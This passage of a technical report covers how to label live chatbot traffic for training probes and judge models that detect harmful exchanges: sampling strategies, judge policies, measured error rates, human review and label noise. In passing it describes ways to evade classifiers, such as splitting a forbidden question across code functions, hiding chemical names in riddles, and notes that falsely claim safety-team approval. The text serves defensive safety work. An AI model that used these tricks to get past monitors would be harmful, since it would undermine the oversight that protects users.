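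Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit over random selection in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*. They trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, using labels from crowdworkers, GPT-5.2 or the open model Qwen3.5. They started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds, chosen by entropy, BALD, Core-Set, BADGE or at random. They repeated this with four classifiers and ten random seeds.

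Entropy sampling had an average F1 across rounds of 0.658 with human labels, compared with 0.647 for random sampling. The averages were 0.671 and 0.664 with GPT-5.2's labels, and 0.635 and 0.628 with Qwen3.5's. Entropy sampling had the highest average in 11 of the 12 combinations of classifier and label source, so the advantage may be real, but it is too small to matter much. Core-Set and BADGE often did worse than random sampling.

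The difference in prevalence probably explains much of the contrast with OpenAI's study. Before selecting comments to label, Hakimi and colleagues had used a language model to reduce about 278,000 comments to the 26,000 about immigration. About 22% of these were hostile, so 500 random labels would contain about 110 hostile comments. Five hundred random exchanges from the running example would contain 0.25 harmful ones on average. Hakimi and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to an unfiltered pool. A developer that samples from the exchanges its probe escalates has done some of the same filtering, but in the earlier example only 45 of the 5,500 escalated exchanges, or 0.8%, were harmful. Because this is still far below 22%, selection could help more there than it did for Hakimi and colleagues.

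Cheap labels also reduce the need for active learning. Hakimi and colleagues paid about $44 for 530 crowdworker labels and $28 for GPT-5.2 to label the whole pool. One of their classifiers reached an F1 of 0.703 when trained on human labels chosen by entropy sampling, and 0.771 when trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels. At the same price per comment, labelling the running example's 100,000 exchanges would cost about $108. This estimate is too low for most chatbots, because the comments had a median length of 14 words and exchanges can run to thousands. A service with millions of exchanges a day would also have to pay for labelling every day.

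A developer that can pay for a judge to read every exchange still needs to select some for people to check. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) proposes using several language models together as annotators. It argues that earlier methods either did worse than training on correct labels or still required a lot of human annotation.

### Labels as a by-product of a cascade

A cascade already does a form of active learning. In the two-threshold design by Kramár and colleagues, the probe sends uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the running example, that would be 8,000 exchanges. The cascade needs the larger model's verdicts anyway, so where users' terms allow training, the developer can store them as labels at little extra cost.

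Kramár and colleagues considered two ways to choose which cases to defer. The simpler one is the distance rule above, which defers cases within a set distance of the probe's threshold on either side. The better one sets the lower and upper limits separately, using validation data. A developer can reuse those limits to select examples for labelling, but they are chosen to minimise the current system's errors and may not select the most useful training examples.

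Anthropic's cascades send all traffic that scores above a single threshold to the second stage, including the highest-scoring traffic. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version without probes in which a small language model passed on about 10% of traffic. Their final system uses a probe as the first stage, and its second stage combines the probe's score with the score from a separate text classifier. A developer with such a system should store the text classifier's own score, because training a new probe on the combined score would partly teach it to repeat the old probe's mistakes.

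In a cascade, the language model doesn't label exchanges that the probe confidently gets wrong. A harmful exchange that scores 0.02 falls below the lower limit, so it doesn't go to the language model, and both entropy and distance rank it near the bottom. A whole class of attacks can be missed this way. For example, an averaging probe gives low scores to harmful requests buried in long conversations, so retraining on deferred cases alone would add few examples of them. In Google DeepMind's design, benign exchanges that score above the upper limit also go unlabelled. The system treats them as attacks without consulting the language model, and a user's complaint may be the only sign of a mistake.

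To cover these cases, a developer can also send the language model some of the exchanges about which the probe is confident. The language model can check every exchange above the upper limit, because there are few of them, and a random share of those below the lower limit. In the running example, checking 2% of the 92,000 exchanges outside the band would add 1,840 verdicts and raise the language model's share of traffic from 8% to just under 10%. Random checks will rarely find a missed attack, for the reasons given in the previous section. The developer can improve the odds by adding exchanges on which the probe and a text classifier disagree. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the two protected better than either alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes.

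The language model's verdicts need more care when the probe is confident. Kramár and colleagues found that deferring more than the optimal share of prompts to the language model increased the system's overall error, although the error bars are wide. The language model was apparently less accurate than the probe on the additional prompts. If it contradicts a confident probe, a person should therefore decide the label before the exchange enters the training set.

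### Why the median score is a poor guide

In their cascade, McKenzie and colleagues sent the language model the conversations whose scores were closest to the median. They didn't use 0.5 because their probes were poorly calibrated, so errors were most common at a different score. A deployed system can compute the median from its recent scores without knowing the true labels. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was a reasonable estimate of the score that separated the two classes.

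On live traffic, the median exchange is plainly benign, such as a request for a recipe or help with holiday plans. In the running example of 100,000 exchanges, selecting the 8% closest to the median would mean labelling ranks 46,000 to 54,000. The first probe in this report, with its assumed recall of 90%, flagged only the top 1,045 and missed five harmful exchanges. If those five were spread evenly over the rest, the 8,000 selected exchanges would contain 0.4 of them on average, so the developer would pay for thousands of labels almost entirely on benign exchanges.

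McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend the method for deployment, where a probe would flag high-stakes conversations for further processing. A developer can still use the method's idea of choosing examples by rank when the scores are poorly calibrated. If the probe flags the top 1% of traffic, the developer can label exchanges ranked between the top 0.5% and the top 2%.

### Doubtful labels and repetitive batches

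A judge is often least accurate on exchanges near the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, wrongly flagged 14% of Kramár and colleagues' short hard negatives but only 0.3% of ordinary short prompts. A developer that spends its whole labelling budget near the threshold may therefore buy many wrong labels where they shift the threshold most. It can instead assign these exchanges to human reviewers and leave the easier ones to the judge. Selecting exchanges on which probes disagree also helps, because it gives lower priority to those that every probe scores near the threshold. If reviewers can't agree on an exchange, the developer may do better to clarify its policy than to train on a majority vote.

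*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which examines how annotation errors by language models affect research findings, tests a more direct method of choosing texts for human checking. A separate model predicts which of the language model's labels are wrong, and texts with a higher predicted error are more likely to be selected. The method also includes 10% uniform sampling for stability.

Judge labels may also make later rounds of active learning less effective. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on such labels were more often confident when they were wrong. With human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. Selection by uncertainty would miss these confident errors. Part of the increase may come from the amount of training data, since the classifiers had about 25,000 labels from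 a language model but only 3,800 from people. Either way, a developer that trains mostly on judge labels has more reason to check some confident cases.

The highest-ranked exchanges also tend to resemble each other. If 300 users paste in the same template and the probe scores each copy at about 0.9, the copies can fill a batch of 200. Luccioli and colleagues describe how uncertainty sampling can repeatedly select examples from one noisy part of the boundary. They instead make each example's chance of selection proportional to its uncertainty, so that less uncertain examples are sometimes chosen. Their algorithm considers the examples in random order and accepts or rejects each one separately. A developer could do the same as exchanges arrive, without storing and sorting the whole pool, which suits a service with short retention periods.

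Randomising also lets the developer use inverse-probability weights to estimate rates for all traffic, because every selected exchange had a known chance of selection. This is impossible if the developer takes only the 200 exchanges closest to the threshold.

Randomising doesn't remove near-duplicates, so the developer still has to limit them. Smaller batches also help, because once the probe has learned from the first few near-duplicates, its scores for the rest usually become more certain. Ten batches of 200 take hardly more time or money than one of 2,000, unless human reviewers cause delays between rounds.

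### Dividing a labelling budget

For a budget of 2,000 labels, a reasonable starting point is OpenAI's mix with a separate share for disagreement.

| Labels | Selected from | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | All traffic, at random | Estimates for the whole traffic, and kinds of exchange that no score singles out |
| 500 | Exchanges well above the threshold, at random | Harmful examples and confident false alarms |
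| 700 | Exchanges close to the threshold, with a limit per group | A more accurate boundary |
| 300 | Exchanges on which several probes, or a probe and a text classifier, disagree | Gaps in the training data and confident misses |

No experiment supports these exact shares. The random quarter is larger than the 10% in *Large Language Model Hacking* because a probe's scores provide little information about attacks unlike those it was trained on. Harmful exchanges will be rare in the random share, so a judge can label it and a person only needs to check what the judge marks as harmful. If judge labels are cheap, the developer can make the random share several times larger without taking human labels away from the other three shares.

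The best mix of examples to label also changes as the probe improves. OpenAI adjusted its mix as the data changed and according to which categories it most wanted to improve. A new probe with few harmful examples benefits most from labels on high-scoring exchanges. Once it has several hundred varied harmful examples, labelling exchanges near the threshold will probably help more.

A developer can test this on its own traffic by training one probe with the 700 exchanges close to the threshold and another with 700 random ones from the escalated stratum, keeping the rest of the training data the same. It can then compare the probes' recall at the same false positive rate on a separate test set. If they perform about equally well, as Hakimi and colleagues' results suggest they might in a well-filtered pool, the developer can drop the more complicated rule and sample the escalated exchanges at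 random.

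## Labelling with prompted language models and human reviewers

Once a developer has chosen the exchanges to label, it has to define harm precisely enough that different reviewers would give an exchange the same label. People are too slow and expensive to read everything, so a language model judge can label most of the exchanges while human reviewers concentrate on those it is likely to get wrong.

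### Writing the policy

A judge's prompt consists of a written policy, instructions for the answer, and the exchange. If the policy lists only what is forbidden, the boundary is unclear, and the judge will probably flag many harmless exchanges on the same subject. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, therefore list both what is forbidden and what is allowed. For example, their policy on chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. They used the policy to generate training data, but a judge needs both lists too. The judge prompt in *CourtGuard* (2026) includes both for each category. Its policy forbids diagnosing an illness without expressing uncertainty or recommending a doctor, but permits general medical information.

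For a probe that screens for cyberattacks, a short policy might contain these rules:

1. Working code or detailed instructions for breaking into systems without permission are harmful.
2. Explanations of past breaches, reviews of the user's own code and exercises on training platforms are benign.
3. A code review is harmful, despite rule 2, if the user also asks for an attack on a named live system.
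4. A user's claim to be a security professional does not make a harmful request benign.

Language model judges are less accurate when a policy includes exceptions like the third rule. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies, which averaged about 20 rules each. The models had to identify every rule that a conversation violated and no others. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when some rules modified others, and 12.9% when the policies also relied on invented concepts.

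These scores can look alarming even when a model judges each rule accurately. With 20 rules and independent errors, a model that judges each rule correctly 97% of the time gets all 20 right in only 54% of cases. At 95% accuracy per rule, this falls to 36%, and at 90% to 12%. A developer that needs only a yes-or-no label also gets the correct one when the judge flags a harmful exchange under the wrong rule. Still, the drop is a good reason to keep exceptions few and write each one next to the rule it modifies.

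The developer can also ask the model about one rule at a time. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested this on the policy of the social network Bluesky with a small safety model, using ten calls per post, one for each type of harm. Separate questions cost more, and their false positives can add up. If each of ten questions had a false positive rate of 0.3% and the errors were independent, about 3% of benign posts would receive at least one wrong flag.

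Borderline examples in the prompt help the judge apply the rules. For example, the prompt could pair a benign question about how attackers exploited a known flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach with a harmful request to adapt the same attack to a particular company's server. Each example should include its verdict and the reason for it. The developer should keep these examples out of any set it uses to measure the judge's errors, because the prompt already contains their verdicts.

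The exchange may also contain text aimed at the judge, such as a note claiming that a safety team has approved the request. The prompt should therefore mark where the exchange begins and ends, and tell the judge to treat everything in between as material to assess.

### Showing the judge the input or the whole exchange

Kramár and colleagues showed their judges only the user's input, which is all their probe scores. This works when the request is plainly harmful, but some attacks are hard to recognise without the answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe a user who scatters a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. In another attack, a riddle replaces the names of chemicals with phrases such as "winter's breath". The answer looks harmless by itself, but a reader who also sees the riddle can recognise it as instructions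 for making an acid.

Cunningham and colleagues compared a pair of classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs, with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. People whom Anthropic paid to attack the systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the pair, and two in 226,000 against the single classifier. The single classifier's rate was less than half the pair's, but both counts of vulnerabilities are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the single classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time. The attacks themselves provide a stronger argument for reading the whole exchange, and that argument also applies to prompted judges.

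When the judge reads the whole exchange, the policy has to cover harmful requests that the model refused. Such an exchange is harmful if the policy concerns what the user wanted, but benign if it concerns what the model provided. The choice depends on which text the probe scores. A probe that scores only the input has no access to the response, so labels based on the response could give it identical requests with opposite labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) contains separate prompts for judging the user's last message and the model's last response. A developer can collect both labels for each exchange and train each probe on the ones that suit it.

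Neither answer shows which tokens are harmful. Suppose the first 300 tokens of a response explain how websites store passwords, and the next 50 are code for stealing them. The judge labels the exchange harmful. In another exchange, the same 300 tokens come before advice on choosing a password manager, and the judge labels it benign. If a developer trains a probe to predict these labels at every token, the first 300 tokens appear once with y = 1 and once with y = 0. The cross-entropy for those tokens is lowest at p = 0.5, so the probe learns to score the harmless explanation 0.5.

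Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by changing the loss function so that tokens with low scores get little weight. A developer could also ask the judge to quote the first harmful passage, which would give approximate token labels and help a human reviewer find the problem faster. The developer would have to check the quotations, since a judge can give the right verdict but quote the wrong passage.

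### Output format and abstentions

The judge's answer needs a fixed format so that software can read it. In the template from *LPG* (2026), the model first analyses the user's intent, including any that role-play or a hypothetical story might disguise. It then picks out the relevant rules, assesses each one, and writes either "safe" or "unsafe" with the numbers of the violated rules. If the developer later relaxes a rule, it can use these numbers to find the "unsafe" labels it has to review.

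McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o give a reason, then a score from 1 to 10, then its confidence on the same scale. A language model generates text in order, so the reason can influence the score only if it comes first. But written reasoning doesn't always help. When they used prompted models as monitors, reasoning raised the mean AUROC of Gemma-3-12B from 0.908 to 0.959 and lowered that of Llama-3.3-70B from 0.970 to 0.928.

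Some of the labelling models' answers will be unusable. When the models wrote out their reasoning, 77.3% of the answers from the smallest Llama model were invalid, compared with 0.1% from Claude Sonnet 4. Models also often refused to assess the test conversations. The developer should never record a refusal or an invalid answer as benign, because a model is more likely to refuse when the text is harmful.

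A judge that must answer yes or no will guess in doubtful cases. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose intent or context is open to misinterpretation. A labelling prompt could separate two reasons for abstaining. If the policy does not cover the case, someone has to extend the policy. If the judge lacks context, it may need to see earlier turns of the conversation.

### Measured error rates

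Kramár and colleagues give the most detailed error rates for judges on data used to build a deployed probe. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attacks and short hard negatives. The ordinary prompts came from coding traffic, and the researchers assumed they were benign.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
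| Short hard negatives wrongly flagged | 14.09% | 6.71% | 25.50% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives wrongly flagged | 19.67% | 13.11% | 14.75% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.01% | 11.37% |
| Long attacks missed | 6.06% | 13.42% | 55.41% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 13.51% | 20.85% | 27.41% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.65% | 33.87% | 41.76% |

Pro, the larger model, raised fewer false alarms than Flash but missed more attacks, as if it had a higher threshold. Pro also costs more to run, partly because it often reasoned for much longer than the 128-token minimum set by Kramár and colleagues. Flash Lite's 55.41% for long attacks suggests that a small judge is a poor choice for long conversations.

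The percentages for hard negatives are imprecise. They are consistent with a test set of 149 short prompts, of which Flash flagged 21 and Pro 10. With so few prompts, Flash's true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 21%, and Pro's from 4% to 12%. Some of the 0.3% of ordinary prompts that Flash flagged may also have been real attacks, since nobody had checked each one. A false positive rate of 0.3% would still produce about 300 false positives in the running example, which assumes that only 50 of 100,000 exchanges are harmful.

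Kramár and colleagues also wrote eight other prompts. Some were much simpler than the original, while others added instructions to correct earlier classifiers' mistakes. None had both fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks than the original. A prompt that reduced one error increased the other roughly in proportion, so rewording the prompt had much the same effect as moving a threshold. However, they compared the prompts on short attacks and ordinary traffic. A prompt with more borderline examples might reduce errors on hard negatives, where Flash's false positive rate was nearly 50 times as high as on ordinary traffic.

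These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. GPT-5.5's results on *SafePyramid* show that a 2026 model still misapplies long policies, but the benchmark's exact-match score doesn't separate false positives from misses, so a developer has to measure both error rates for its own judge and policy.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and policy-reading models

Anthropic tried prompted classifiers before it fine-tuned its own. Sharma and colleagues say it switched because fine-tuning lets a developer correct weaknesses systematically by adding training examples, and because a specialised model needs less computation. But with a fine-tuned classifier, a new policy requires new training data and another round of training. A fine-tuned classifier may also apply someone else's policy. Llama Guard 4, for instance, uses the categories of harm it was trained on unless the developer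 overrides them.

Developers combine the two approaches in policy-reading models, which they train to apply whatever policy the prompt contains. OpenAI released two such models with open weights in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. Both are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal model that OpenAI trained by rewarding consistent judgements on policy-labelling tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

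OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares the models with GPT-5 on an internal test. Each model receives several policies at once, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference labels for all of them. The 120b model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The specialised model is much smaller, so the result favours specialisation, but the margin is narrow and OpenAI designed the test. TechInformed reports that OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

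Models that label content by reading a policy need too much computation to check every exchange. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how small classifiers pick out content about biology or self-harm, which one such model, Safety Reasoner, then reviews. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computation in some recent launches.

Labelling is less demanding than live monitoring because it covers only a sample and no user is waiting for the result. A developer can start with a prompted or policy-reading model and adapt it the same day the policy changes. The open models also run on the developer's own machines, which helps if conversations must not leave a protected environment. A fine-tuned classifier makes more sense once the policy is stable and the developer has thousands of checked labels to train it on.

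### Soft labels

A judge's yes or no hides how doubtful a case was, whereas a soft label preserves the doubt. With a soft label of y = 0.7, the cross-entropy is

−[0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)]

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Training therefore moves the probe's score towards 0.7, whereas a hard label of 1 would keep pushing it towards 1.

Fine-tuned classifiers usually output a probability directly. For prompted models, McKenzie and colleagues calculated one from two prepared answers, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. If the model assigns these answers log-likelihoods of a and b, the probability is

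e^a / (e^a + e^b).

If a is larger than b by 1, the result is 0.73. The method also avoids refusals, because the model doesn't have to write an answer. If an API doesn't return likelihoods, the developer can run the judge ten times and use the share of "harmful" verdicts. This costs ten times as much, and a judge that consistently misapplies the policy will still appear certain.

A probability is useful as a label only if it is roughly accurate. Most of McKenzie and colleagues' prompted models were poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.73 didn't mean that 73% of conversations with that score were high-stakes. A developer can correct this by having people label a few hundred exchanges across the range of scores, then replacing each score with the share of similarly scored exchanges that they found harmful.

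Cunningham and colleagues compared hard and soft labels for their probe. They based the hard labels on how each synthetic exchange was generated and took the soft labels from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. The probe performed similarly with both. This may be because most synthetic exchanges are clearly harmful or clearly benign, so their soft labels would be close to 0 or 1. Live traffic contains more doubtful cases, so soft labels could matter more there, but this is untested. Hard labels are a reasonable default, and the developer can store the judge's probabilities for a later comparison.

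### Agreement between judges and people

McKenzie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels by rating 20 conversations from each of their six datasets, with two raters for each conversation. They counted scores above 5 as high-stakes and scores below 5 as low-stakes. On average, a rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86.68% of conversations, but with the other rater on only 77.64%.

One would expect this if GPT-4o were nearly always right and people made independent mistakes. If each person errs on 13.3% of conversations, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.867² + 0.133² = 77% of cases. But the sample favoured GPT-4o, because the researchers had already removed every conversation it classed as doubtful. Agreement on unfiltered live traffic would probably be lower.

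Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, a multilingual set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, where people agreed with GPT-4o on 75% of prompts and with each other on 58%. Many of these prompts require cultural knowledge to judge. One asks for a funny story about sati, the historical practice in which a widow burned to death on her husband's funeral pyre. A reviewer who doesn't know the word could easily consider the request harmless.

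Raw agreement also depends on how common each label is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Half of McKenzie and colleagues' conversations were high-stakes, so chance agreement was about 50%. At that level, kappa is about 0.55 between two people and 0.73 between a person and GPT-4o.

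Correcting for chance agreement matters much more when harm is rare. Suppose that two reviewers label 1,000 exchanges, agree that 30 are harmful and 940 benign, and disagree about the other 30, with each calling 15 of them harmful. They agree on 97% of exchanges. But each calls 45 exchanges (4.5%) harmful, so they would agree on 0.045² + 0.955² = 91.4% by chance, and kappa is only 0.65. They agreed on half of the 60 exchanges that at least one of them considered harmful.

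### Organising human review

General reviewers can recognise harassment or threats after some training, but only an expert can tell whether a page of chemistry would help someone make a weapon. Experts are scarce, so a developer may want to turn part of their knowledge into a checklist. Sharma and colleagues used a similar checklist to grade answers to dangerous questions. A language model listed the details a useful answer would contain, and another model call awarded a point for each detail present. They counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as many points as the answer from a model without safeguards. An expert could check such a list once, and general reviewers or a judge could then apply it to many exchanges. But a list can miss an unusual method, so an expert should still see answers that score just below the threshold.

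Two reviewers should label each important exchange independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, which could influence them. If they disagree, a more experienced reviewer, called the adjudicator, decides and writes down the reason. Adjudication often reveals a gap in the policy, and the developer can add the case to the judge's prompt as a borderline example. If the adjudicator can't decide, the developer can leave the exchange out or give it a soft label of 0.5.

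Human labels for long conversations are expensive. If a reviewer takes three minutes per exchange and costs $40 an hour, each review costs $2. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8 cents per label for TikTok comments, which are much shorter.

Reviewing can also harm the reviewers. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. *Time* reported in 2023 that an OpenAI contractor had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. A developer should limit daily hours on disturbing material, let reviewers decline particular topics, and pay for psychological support. When exchanges involve weapons, the greater danger is that reviewers learn something they could misuse, so only a small, vetted group should read them.

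### Dividing the work

Suppose the developer gives its judge the 7,000 exchanges from the earlier sampling example, 5,000 that the probe escalated and 2,000 from the audit. Under the assumptions used so far, about 41 of them are harmful. If the judge has Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rates and every benign escalated exchange is as difficult as an expert's hard negative, it will mark about 740 exchanges as harmful and be right about 37 or 38 of them. The actual number of false positives should be lower, because many escalated exchanges will be easier to judge. The other numbers in the table are also assumptions.

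| Sent to human reviewers | Exchanges | Readings per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the judge marks as harmful | up to 740 | 2 |
| Exchanges that the judge calls benign and a separate text classifier calls harmful | 200 | 2 |
| Exchanges on which the judge abstains | 140 | 2 |
| A random share of the rest | 300 | 1 |

At three minutes per reading, this takes 123 hours and costs about $4,900, before adjudication. Having two people read all 7,000 exchanges would take 700 hours and cost $28,000. About 3% of the exchanges in the smaller workload would be harmful, compared with 0.6% of the whole sample, so the limits on reviewers' daily hours matter more.

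Reviewers need to check every positive only where harm is rare. In a rare category, false positives would outnumber correct labels if left unchecked, and each confirmed example is valuable for training. In a common category such as harassment, the judge may produce thousands of positives, and reviewing a random 300 is enough to estimate its precision to within about six percentage points.

The random share can reveal broad problems, such as a judge that abstains too rarely or misunderstands a language, but it will seldom reveal a missed attack. At Flash's error rate, the judge would miss three or four of the 41 harmful exchanges, and the 300 random exchanges would include fewer than 0.2 of those misses on average. To estimate the miss rate, the developer can give the judge a few hundred curated attacks with known labels. The developer can also mix some of these attacks into the human reviewers'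 queue to check whether they are paying attention.

Reviewers' decisions will lead to changes in the policy, especially in the first weeks. The developer should record which version of the policy and which judge model produced each label. After a change, the developer can rerun the judge on all 7,000 exchanges and send reviewers only the exchanges whose labels changed.

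## The effect of wrong labels, and how to correct for them

The running sample is assumed to contain 100,000 exchanges, 50 of them harmful. Suppose a judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash's false positive rate of 0.3% and recall of 91.4% labels the whole sample. It would mark about 300 benign and 46 harmful exchanges as harmful, so only 13% of its positives would be correct. It would also miss the other four harmful exchanges, making about 304 errors in total. Labelling the whole sample benign without reading it, as Kramár and colleagues did with their traffic, would produce only 50 errors.

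### Judge labels compared with assuming that traffic is benign

Fewer label errors don't necessarily make a better probe. Suppose the developer also trains on 5,000 curated harmful examples. If the 50 live harmful exchanges resemble these, labelling them benign has little effect, because about 99% of the training examples of that kind still have the correct label. But ten of the 50 might use a disguise that doesn't appear in the curated data. Every training example of that disguise would then be labelled benign, and the probe would learn to classify it as benign. Finding such attacks is one of the main reasons to use live traffic.

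At its usual recall, the judge would correctly label nine of the ten harmful exchanges, but it would also label 300 harmless ones as harmful, and the probe would be trained on those mistakes. Even a probe that copied the judge exactly would be better than the first probe in this report, which flagged 1,045 exchanges, only 45 of them harmful. The copied mistakes do more damage in a cascade where the same judge is the second classifier, because the judge will flag all 300 harmless exchanges again. It would reject most of the false alarms from a probe with different weaknesses.

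Positive-unlabelled learning offers a third choice. The developer treats the curated attacks as known positives and the traffic as a mixture of unknown labels. Let U₀ be the probe's average loss over all traffic if every exchange has a benign label, and let N₀ and P₀ be the same average over the benign and the harmful exchanges alone. With prevalence π,

U₀ = (1 − π)N₀ + πP₀.

The developer can estimate the benign part of the loss, (1 − π)N₀, as U₀ − πP₀, using the curated attacks to estimate P₀. Training then minimises this estimate plus the loss on the curated attacks with their correct label. A flexible classifier can make the estimate negative, even though the true loss cannot be, so Kiryo and colleagues proposed in 2017 to keep it from falling below zero.

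At a prevalence of 0.05%, the correction subtracts the equivalent of 50 exchanges from a sum over 100,000, so the probe will be almost the same as one trained with all traffic labelled benign. The correction also assumes that live attacks resemble the curated ones, so it doesn't help with the new disguise. It is more useful for common categories such as harassment, where labelling all traffic benign would mislabel a much larger share.

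### Uniform noise

The simplest model of label errors assumes that they strike at random. Let a be the chance that a harmful exchange gets a benign label, b the chance that a benign exchange gets a harmful label, and η the true probability that an exchange with given activations is harmful. A harmful label can arise in two ways. Either the exchange is harmful and the label is correct, with probability η(1 − a), or the exchange is benign and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − η)b. The probability of a harmful label is therefore

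η(1 − a) + (1 − η)b = (1 − a − b)η + b.

With enough data and a suitable design, a probe trained on these labels learns the probability of a harmful label instead of η. If a + b is below 1, this probability rises with η, so the probe still ranks exchanges correctly. If a + b equals 1, the probability is b for every exchange, and the labels contain no information about which exchanges are harmful. Shuffling all the labels in a training set produces this case. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shuffled the labels used to train probes that predict whether a model answers medical questions correctly. The mean AUROC fell from between 0.710 and 0.770 with the real labels to 0.488, which is close to guessing.

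Wrong labels distort a probe's calibration even when they don't change how it ranks exchanges. With the judge's error rates, a = 0.086 and b = 0.003, an exchange that is certain to be harmful scores 0.914. A system that acts on scores of 0.9 or more would therefore not act on any exchange whose true probability of harm is below about 98%. The developer can reverse the formula to correct the scores, but it is simpler to choose a new threshold on correctly labelled examples.

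Random errors also waste data. Suppose a linear probe's weights point from the average benign activation to the average harmful one. Benign exchanges wrongly labelled harmful bring the two averages closer together. This doesn't change the direction between them on average, but it makes that direction harder to estimate. If k of n positives are correct and both classes vary equally, the n positives give about as precise an estimate as k²/n correct ones would. The judge's 346 positives, of which 46 are correct, are therefore about as informative as six correctly labelled harmful examples.

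### Errors concentrated on hard negatives

A judge's mistakes are concentrated among hard negatives, and Flash wrongly flagged 14% of these. If 2,000 of the benign exchanges in the sample were security questions of similar difficulty, they would account for about 282 of the 300 false positives. The other 97,950 benign exchanges would account for only 18.

If the judge picked those 282 questions at random, a probe would learn to score security questions at about 0.14, which is too low to trigger the system. But a judge tends to make the same mistake on similar texts. Suppose that 300 of the questions contain working exploit code and that the judge flags 280 of them. For these questions b is 0.93, so a + b exceeds 1 and the ranking reverses. The probe learns to score a harmless question with exploit code at about 0.93 and a real attack at 0.91.

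The same can happen with missed attacks. Flash missed attacks rewritten as stories more than twice as often as it missed short attacks. If the misses share a recognisable style, retraining can make a probe miss attacks it used to catch.

Research on other text classifiers also suggests that systematic label errors do more harm than random ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a 2022 finding about BERT, an older language model that researchers often fine-tune as a classifier. BERT performed well despite artificial label noise, but much worse when the chance of a wrong label depended on the text.

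### Experiments on probes with corrupted labels

Most experiments on probes have used random errors, the milder kind. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) took 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels in 11 steps, and tested the probes on unaltered labels. They compared ordinary linear probes with probes that read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features, which they had hoped would make probes more resistant to noise, gave no meaningful improvement at any noise level.

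Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports the opposite result for detecting personal details. Probes on sparse autoencoder features generally outperformed ordinary probes when 1% to 50% of the training labels were wrong. But Goodfire created these errors by relabelling one type of personal detail as another, for example an address as a phone number, so the text still counted as personal. That is a less basic mistake than a judge makes when it confuses harmful with benign exchanges.

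*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) tested smaller amounts of noise. With 5%, 10% or 15% of labels flipped at random, the correlation between its linear probes and sparse autoencoder features fell only slightly.

Training that tolerates 5% label noise may still fail when harm is rare. Flipping 5% of the labels in the running example would leave 47 or 48 correct positives among about 5,000 false ones. By the k²/n rule, all these positives together would be worth less than half of one clean example.

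Kantamneni and colleagues also examined CoLA, a dataset with naturally occurring label errors. It contains English sentences that linguists labelled as grammatical or not. A probe trained on it disagreed with some of the labels, and many of the disputed sentences had been labelled grammatical but plainly weren't, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The researchers then had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B vote on 1,000 random sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. Native speakers had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check, so the models probably made some of the mistakes.

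The probe was roughly 75% accurate when measured against the majority vote on separate sentences, about the same as the labels it had learned from. If the label errors had been random, a good probe could have been much more accurate than its labels. Systematic errors would explain why it wasn't, but grammar may also be hard to read from activations.

On the sentences with disputed labels, a classifier that used one sparse autoencoder feature was more accurate than one that used 128, which was clearly more accurate than the ordinary probe. A classifier with fewer inputs is less able to learn the mistakes in its labels. This is one result on one dataset, but it suggests comparing a simple probe with a flexible one when a language model provides the labels.

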